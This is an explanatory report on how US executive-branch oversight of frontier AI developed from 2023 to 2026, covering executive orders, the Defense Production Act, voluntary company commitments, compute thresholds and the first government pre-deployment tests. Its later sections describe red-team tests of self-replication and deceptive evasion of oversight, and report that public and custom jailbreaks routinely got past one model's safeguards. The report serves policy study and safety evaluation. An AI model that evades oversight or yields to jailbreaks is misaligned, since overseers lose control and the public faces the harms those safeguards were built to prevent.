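# How US executive-branch oversight of AI has changed since 2023, and how it is revised

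## The instruments a president can use, and how each is changed

In the United States, oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests mainly with the president. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Oversight instead relies on presidential directives, agency instructions for carrying them out, and agreements between AI companies and the White House. Joe Biden's administration obtained the first company commitments in July 2023 and issued Executive Order 14110 that October. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, then in June 2026 signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of new models before release. A White House task force on AI and a voluntary accord with six technology executives followed in the autumn of 2026.

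Presidents use directives because they are quick. A president can sign one without waiting for Congress to legislate or for an agency to finish a rule, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). The next president can usually undo the directive just as quickly, though the speed depends on the instrument. Five kinds of instrument matter for AI.

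### Executive orders

An executive order is a numbered, written directive from the president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the form, but presidents since George Washington have issued similar directives, and courts accept the practice. Courts do examine the authority for a particular order. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) gives two possible sources of that authority: the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, or power delegated by Congress. An order with neither has no legal effect.

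The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck the order down. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the framework that courts still use. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. An order for an AI company to stop training a model, with no statute behind it, would fall in the uncertain category at best.

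An executive order binds agencies because the president manages them, but it can bind a company only if a statute allows the government to impose the duty. The government can also influence companies less forcefully by attaching conditions to what it buys, though this power has limits. Richards cites a 1996 decision in which a federal appeals court threw out an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

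The usual drafting procedure comes from a 1962 order by John F. Kennedy. A draft goes to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects comments from other agencies, then to the Justice Department for legal review, then to the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the government's official gazette, and back to the president. Presidents have skipped these steps for significant orders, with no consequence for the orders. The requirement to publish is firmer. The National Archives' *Federal Register Act* exempts orders that affect only federal agencies and their staff, but the eCFR's *Documents required to be filed for public inspection and published* covers every order in the numbered series.

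An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president replaces it. A president can do this with a single new order. Richards gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors post notices telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it in 2009. Congress can stop such a cycle by writing an order's terms into statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. It can also repeal an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse to fund it. It seldom does either, because a president who likes the order can veto the bill. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders.

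### National security memoranda

A national security memorandum also directs agencies and has the same legal force as an executive order. The Justice Department said in 2000 that a presidential directive's legal force depends on its substance, not its title. Biden called these documents National Security Memoranda (NSMs), and Trump calls them National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs).

The main difference is that no law requires the White House to publish these documents, and many are classified. *The Use of Presidential Directives to Make and Implement U.S. Policy* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that most of the directives and policy papers produced since 1947 were still classified, and that the National Security Council did not routinely tell Congress when it issued one. Recent presidents have been more open, though to varying degrees. According to *Presidential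 Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Biden published almost all of his 25 memoranda, including the first on AI in October 2024. Trump kept most of the 36 from his first term unpublished, but withheld one of the eight he had issued in his second term by October 2025.

A later directive can replace an earlier one, and both may be secret, which leaves outsiders unsure which rules apply. Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations became public only because Edward Snowden leaked it, and the first Trump administration never published the 2018 memorandum that rescinded it. Congress can still respond with legislation when it learns enough about a directive. In 1984 Ronald Reagan gave the National Security Agency control over government computers holding sensitive but unclassified information. Congress responded with the Computer Security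 Act of 1987, which reaffirmed that a civilian standards agency was responsible for those systems and limited the NSA to technical help.

### OMB memoranda and agency rules

An OMB memorandum sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. Its authority comes from the president's power over the executive branch and partly from the AI in Government Act of 2020, in which Congress directed OMB to issue such guidance. The memorandum does not bind companies, although those that sell to the government will find its requirements in their contracts. OMB posts these memoranda on its website and has no general duty to print them in the Federal Register.

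Replacing a memorandum requires another memorandum. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) that a new president can have agency guidance, like executive orders, withdrawn immediately, because agencies issue guidance without formal procedure. If a statute requires the guidance, OMB can rewrite it but cannot withdraw it without replacing it.

Agency rules are much harder to change. A rule can bind companies directly, with the force of law, because an agency issues it under power that Congress delegated. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes the steps that the Administrative Procedure Act sets. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, takes public comments, considers them, and publishes a final rule that in most cases takes effect at least 30 days later. Most agencies must also send significant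 rules to OMB for review. The Act counts amending or repealing a rule as rulemaking, so an agency has to go through the same process to do either.

An agency that repeals a rule must also explain why. Anyone the repeal injures can sue, and the court will consider whether the agency examined the evidence and gave a reasoned analysis for the change. Agencies have sometimes claimed "good cause" to skip public comment on a repeal, but courts have typically rejected the claim. A president normally cannot avoid these requirements by amending regulations directly. Trump's July 2018 order on hiring administrative law judges did amend three published regulations, but the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) treated this as unusual enough to need a legal analysis.

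Presidents and Congress can sometimes block or cancel a rule faster. A new president can freeze rules that are not yet final, and recent presidents taking over from the other party have done so within days. Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to cancel a recent rule by joint resolution, which also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one. Presidents have generally lacked direct authority to order independent agencies to repeal a rule.

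### Voluntary agreements

A voluntary agreement applies only to the companies that sign it, and its legal force depends on the kind of agreement. A public pledge made at the White House gives no agency new power to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle pursue a company that advertised a safety promise and then broke it, but only under consumer law. A signed testing agreement with an agency can create binding obligations, for instance on confidentiality or on how government staff may use a model.

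No general rule requires publication of these agreements, so the public sees only what the parties choose to release or what someone obtains through a records request. Either side can usually leave after giving whatever notice the agreement requires. Of the five instruments, these agreements are the easiest to create and to abandon. They last because of incentives outside the text, such as a company's desire for federal contracts or its fear that compulsory requirements will replace the voluntary ones.

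### The statutes that reach companies

Three statutes do most of the work when a president wants an AI order to bind private firms.

- The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president put government orders first in the queue at private firms, pay industry to expand production, and gather information from companies, all for the sake of national defence.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests, after declaring a national emergency over a serious threat from abroad.
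- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president, mainly through the Commerce Department, restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses.

The choice of statute affects how easily a later administration can change course. An IEEPA measure depends on a declared emergency, which lapses each year unless the president renews it. Export controls are rules, but Congress exempted them from the usual notice-and-comment requirement, so Commerce can tighten or loosen them far faster than it can change ordinary regulations.

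The parts of the DPA differ greatly in strength. Biden's 2023 order used the information-gathering power in Title VII to require reports from AI developers. Title I, which can compel firms to accept and prioritise contracts, is much stronger. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against the AI company Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, first published in Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) judged that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind and called that an enormous escalation. Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but Rozenshtein argued that this did not make every demand under Title I lawful.

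The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. Its authority lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that never expire. One covers the DPA's voluntary agreements, which, unlike White House pledges, follow a formal procedure that gives cooperating companies a defence against antitrust suits. The information-gathering power is not one of the four, so a reporting duty that depends on it loses its legal basis whenever Congress lets the DPA lapse, even if the president wants to keep it.

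By December 2026 the DPA depended on short extensions. A draft stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending it, alongside other programmes running to 11 December. The stopgap became law in early September and funds the government to the same date, GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A bill before the House would extend the DPA by five years but allow Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

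### What a revocation leaves standing

When a president revokes an order, agencies lose the instruction to act, but much of what they did under it can remain. A final rule gets its legal force from a statute and the rulemaking process, so it stays in effect until the agency repeals it through another rulemaking. An agency's contract with a company runs until it expires or the agency ends it under its terms, perhaps at a cost.

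The lapse of the DPA in autumn 2025 is a rough parallel for what happens to contracts when an order ends, though the lapse of a statute is a bigger loss. Agencies could not make new DPA awards, but contractors generally kept working on those already made and funded, the legal blog Inside Government Contracts reported at the time.

Presidents who want to reverse the effects of an order they revoke therefore also tell agencies to undo what they did under it. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he told agencies in the same document to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that had implemented them. Agencies can withdraw guidance within days of such an instruction, but for final rules it only starts the process of rescinding them.

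### The agencies, and the position at the start of 2023

Most of the federal work on frontier models falls to a small group of offices:

- OMB reviews draft orders and significant rules, and instructs agencies on their own use of AI.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and coordinates federal AI research.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises the president on cybersecurity policy.
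- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and voluntary guidance and has no power to regulate AI companies.
- NIST's AI testing centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026.
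- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers signals intelligence and protects classified systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise.
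- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and has led the White House task force on AI since October 2026.

At the start of 2023 these offices had little law on AI to work with. Trump's Executive Order 13859 of 2019 had directed agencies to favour AI research and avoid needless barriers to it. His Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to list where they used it. The National AI Initiative Act, now a chapter of the U.S. Code, became law on 1 January 2021 and dealt mostly with coordinating research. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

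The 2021 Act's most lasting contribution to oversight may be its definition of AI, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022) describes AI as a "machine-based system" that can pursue objectives set by humans by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The full text, reproduced in a Saint Louis University library guide, adds that such systems perceive their surroundings, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to generate options. Biden's 2023 order adopted this definition. The text on CounselStack shows that Trump's January 2025 order, which set out to replace Biden's policy, did too. The definition has no threshold for capability or computing power, so it covers both spam filters and frontier models. A president who wanted to single out the most powerful systems would have to define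 a narrower category. In early 2023, no federal instrument contained one or required developers to report that they were training such a system.

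## The company commitments and the executive order of 2023

Biden's administration began with the weakest of these instruments, a voluntary agreement. On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) at the White House to announce a shared set of promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also announced that an executive order was in preparation and that the administration would seek legislation. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

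### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the companies' eight commitments. The first was to test new models before major public releases through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. The companies would use outside experts as well as their own staff to test whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could control physical systems or copy itself. They would also test for societal risks such as bias. The second was to share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

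Two commitments dealt with security. In the first, the companies agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. They would limit access to staff whose jobs required it and set up programmes to detect insider threats. In the second, they agreed to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses.

The other four concerned public trust. The companies promised to label AI-generated audio and images, but not text, with watermarks or other marks of origin, and to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of each significant new model. They also made two much looser commitments, to research societal risks and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

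No company promised to give the government a model to test, or to hold back a model that did badly in testing.

The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then released, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models they had to exceed. These commitments would have required almost nothing of companies well behind the frontier, as most of the next signatories were. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). For this second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. It also loosened the testing promise slightly, so that companies had to attend to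 each listed risk only "where relevant" to the model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The agreement had no enforcement mechanism beyond consumer law. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press on the day it was announced, pointed out that some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't say who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the White House had still not created a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

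Wang and colleagues tried to monitor compliance themselves. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original, and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. They stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before that cutoff, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

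Those zeros are only weak evidence that companies broke their commitments. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A low score therefore means that the public could not check whether a company kept its promise, which is a failing in a public promise but a different one from breaking it. The scores also do not show whether a high-scoring company did anything it would not have done without the commitments.

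### What Executive Order 14110 required developers to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers many subjects, including workers, civil rights, privacy, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 sets out the duties of frontier developers, which apply to what the order calls dual-use foundation models.

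According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

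- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous abilities. Without that clause, a company could have argued that a model trained to refuse questions about weapons fell outside the definition.

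Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing such models, or showing an intent to. The companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about three matters:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber security that protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers those tests revealed.

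The tests were to follow guidance that NIST had 270 days to write. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done in four areas: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 required companies to report results but did not itself require them to run the tests.

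A second duty applied to computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines on which developers train models. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a big enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty applied whatever the owner used the machines for, so a cloud provider that trained no models of its own could still have to report.

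Section 4.2 based these reporting duties on the Defense Production Act (DPA). For foreign customers of American cloud companies, it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud providers report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. Providers would also have to bar foreign resellers that did not supply the same information. Because the two sets of duties relied on different statutes, one could have survived if the other had lapsed or been struck down in court.

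Section 4.2 let the Commerce Department demand information about a training run, but it created no licensing requirement and gave the department no power to stop the run or block a release.

### The interim thresholds

Whether a model counts as a dual-use foundation model depends on what it can do, which developers can't establish until they have trained and tested it. A company planning a training run needed a simpler way to tell whether the duties applied. Section 4.2(b) therefore told Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until Commerce did so, the figures in the order itself applied.

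| What was covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Biological sequence data records the order of units such as the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins. The order set the threshold for models trained mainly on this data a thousand times lower than the general one.

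A rule of thumb shows what the main threshold meant in practice. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. About two of the six go into making a prediction, since the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result. The other four or so go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is:

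6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of 10^26, so the model would have fallen below the threshold. To cross it, the model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens at the same size, or more than a trillion parameters with the same text.

The biological threshold was much easier to reach. A model with 30 billion parameters would have crossed 10^23 operations after training on about 560 billion tokens. The order defined dual-use foundation models as trained on "broad data", so a model trained almost entirely on protein sequences might not have counted as one. The interim rule still covered "any model" above the threshold.

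The order measured clusters by their theoretical maximum speed. A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training never reaches the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the cluster ran at 40 per cent of its rated speed, the run would take about 29 days. Training the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 11 days at the same rate.

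A cluster half as fast would not have had to be reported, yet it could still have trained a model above the main threshold in about two months. Several smaller clusters in separate buildings could have done the same if their owner could link them well enough. The government learned from the cluster test where the largest concentrations of computing power were, but it could learn about a very large training run on smaller clusters only from the test for models.

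The order also left some ambiguity about how to count operations. It included both integer and floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers and on numbers with a decimal part) without specifying how precise the numbers had to be. AI chips generally run faster on less precise numbers, so a cluster could be above or below the reporting threshold depending on which rated speed its owner used.

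### Whether computing power is a good test

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data in advance and has to book the machines. The order called for notice of planned training, so it needed a measure that was available at the planning stage. Tests of dangerous abilities come later, when the model exists and someone may already be able to steal it.

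A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a model would "substantially" help an amateur make a weapon. A training run of 10^26 operations is very expensive, so a threshold that high spares universities and small companies the paperwork.

The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Two models with the same total can differ greatly in their data, their design and what their developers did to them after the main training run. A small model trained on the right data could be more useful to someone making a pathogen than a much larger one trained on general text. The drafters evidently knew this, since they set a separate figure for biological models. They did not set one for cyber attacks or for evading human control, the other two dangers in their definition.

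A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so capable models fall below the threshold. At the same time, computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, so more companies cross it with models that are far less dangerous than the most dangerous ones of their time. Raising the threshold would address the second problem but worsen the first.

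In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation objected to computing thresholds when BIS sought views on permanent reporting requirements. BIS treated the thresholds as provisional, and its proposal said that Commerce expected to update the conditions as the technology advanced.

How much these faults matter depends on what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. Under the 2023 order, its developer had to file reports, a small burden for a company that can afford such a large training run, so including a harmless model did little damage. Missing a dangerous one was more serious because the government would get no report on it. A threshold seems defensible for choosing whom to ask for information, if someone keeps revising it, but it would be much harder to defend as a test for banning a model or declaring one safe.

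### Whether the Defense Production Act was the right law

The order's critics in Congress objected more to its use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) than to its thresholds. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that the order's scope was very broad and moved the country towards "a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, answered that the department saw it as "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Khan was right about the text, since section 4.2 contains no approval step. Senator Mike Rounds, also a Republican, objected more mildly. He did not doubt the administration's intentions, but wanted to look at what the DPA "was designed for in the first place" and to act through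 legislation.

The criticism sharpened in 2024. Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, said the order set a dangerous precedent by making developers tell the government if they were "even considering" building novel AI systems (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She overstated the duty, which covered only potential dual-use foundation models and, for the time being, only those above the thresholds. A witness, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, called the use of the DPA "pretty excessive overreach" (House Oversight Committee, *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*).

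Representative Jay Obernolte made the fullest case that June, while questioning Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He said that Congress had meant the DPA to secure munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the AI companies had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that "it's not tanks and missiles", but that AI, chips, data centres and drones were the technology that mattered now. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a campaign group's account of the exchange, added that the Act exists to remedy shortages of critical defence goods. The order did not try to increase AI production, and there was no shortage to fix.

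Raimondo's answer explained why AI matters to defence, but not why the DPA allowed the government to require the reports. BIS made the legal argument in September 2024, when it published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The DPA lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and this expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence to cover more than munitions, including homeland security, energy production, space and directly related activities.

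BIS then tried to show that each kind of report served such a study. It said that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether defence firms would be able to get them. The government needed safety test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare the defence industry for adversaries who had them.

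The first three reasons fit an industrial study fairly well. The last fits less well, because whether a model can copy itself or help a terrorist make a pathogen is mainly a question about public safety. BIS connected that question to industry by saying that the answers would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures.

The order does not say which provision of the Defense Production Act (DPA) it uses, but LawAI identifies section 705, in Title VII. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before BIS published its proposal, finds some objections to this use of the DPA stronger than others. It calls two popular ones legally dubious: that the DPA is about production and so cannot support restrictions, and that AI is not a national emergency.

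LawAI was more troubled by how Commerce would use that power. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Executive Order 14110 called for reports indefinitely, in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime even for such surveys would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers, though his remark has no legal force. Lawfare published a similar objection, that using Title VII to govern frontier models conflicted with the marginal role intended for it.

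The strongest form of the complaint seems to be that, although the wording of section 705 probably covered the 2023 reports, Congress had not obviously meant to create a permanent system for monitoring one industry. No court settled the point. LawAI knew of no lawsuit against the reporting duty when it wrote, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The worry about precedent has outlasted the order, though the parties have switched sides. Rozenshtein found Hegseth's threat against Anthropic ironic because Republicans had called Biden's much milder reporting duty overreach. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act* for the libertarian Cato Institute, blames both parties for turning the Act into a general tool of economic intervention by repeatedly broadening the definition of national defence. In September 2026 Trump said that the DPA and existing national security laws already gave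 the government the power to rein in threats from AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that experts warned such tools had never been tested against frontier models.

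## Putting the 2023 order into practice, November 2023 to January 2025

Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, most of them due within a year. On its first anniversary, in October 2024, the White House reported that agencies had met every deadline so far, completing more than 100 tasks. The count covered agencies' own actions, such as appointing an official, publishing a draft or sending out a survey, which could be completed without changing how any company built or released a model.

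Agencies could do most of this work alone, but they could not test an unreleased model unless its developer provided it, which no law required. Developers' use of the government's safety guidance was also voluntary. But the order's reporting requirements were mandatory, as were the export controls on model weights that BIS added in January 2025.

### A testing institute without regulatory powers

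The order required NIST to write guidance on testing AI, but it did not mention a new institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI.

Like NIST itself, the institute had no regulatory power. It could not require a developer to share a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Because it could not punish companies, showing it unfinished models was less risky for them, but they could also stop sharing them at any time.

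No statute created the institute, so a Commerce Secretary could change its name and mission without asking Congress. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, re-establishing it as CAISI.

In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that AISI had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave AISI access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. In 2023 the companies had not promised access before release. AISI also planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

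The memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). They covered two of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. NIST's announcement set no minimum testing period and gave AISI no say over whether a company released a model that did badly. The government renegotiated both agreements in 2026.

AISI's guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, moved more slowly. NIST published the first public draft on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. An updated draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and NIST invited comments on it until 15 March 2025. The White House had counted the 270-day tasks as complete since July 2024, but this guidance was still a draft when Biden left office, almost two months before the comment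 period closed.

### The first tests of unreleased models

Before Biden left office, AISI published the results of two tests under the new agreements, both run jointly with the UK institute. The tests covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each company received the findings before releasing its model, and the public saw them a few weeks after the release. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are now useful mainly as a record of what the first federal tests could measure.

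The institutes tested Claude's abilities in biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). They tested the same abilities in o1, but not its safeguards (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the released model.

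Some of the tests were questions, and another model usually graded the answers. In others the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. According to the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on an isolated virtual machine. The software then added the result to the next prompt, and the cycle continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

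The American cyber test used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score, Pass@10, was the share of challenges a model solved at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, o1 solved 18 challenges (45 per cent) and the best comparison model solved 14. On an average single attempt, o1 solved 35 per cent of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 30 per cent.

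With so few challenges, small gaps mean little. The institutes estimated the uncertainty by taking the standard deviation of the results and dividing it by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For a score of 45 per cent on 40 tasks that a model either solves or fails, this gives:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

The standard error is therefore about eight percentage points. In the earlier test, Claude solved 32.5 per cent of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent, a difference of one challenge. The lead of o1 was somewhat firmer than its standard error suggests, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

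The table gives the main published scores. The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
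| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The table uses the technical report's score for o1 on the "apprentice" challenges, but NIST's summary gives 36 per cent. That score would put o1 ten points behind the best comparison model instead of level with it.

Claude's column is also not directly comparable with o1's. Claude scored 57 per cent on improving machine-learning models in its own test. A month later, Claude was on the list of comparison models, but the best of those models scored 49 per cent on what was apparently the same test. Either the institutes left Claude out of that comparison or its score changed with the set-up.

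The set-up affected o1's results. The early version had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers changed their prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. The scores might also understate what a determined user could achieve because the testers spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people for the same tasks.

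In biology, the American institute asked multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Claude scored about the same as the comparison models and, in most cases, well below human experts. When the testers gave it specialist software for analysing biological data, its scores rose, sometimes above the experts' level. The same software helped o1, particularly with DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

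The clearest finding was that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, could get past Claude's safeguards. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and succeeded in most cases. The British testers also used their own and succeeded routinely. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. Anthropic had these findings before it released Claude, but a non-binding agreement could not have forced it to fix the problem first.

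Neither test gave a pass-or-fail result. US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to take the o1 results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

### The reporting rule that BIS never finished

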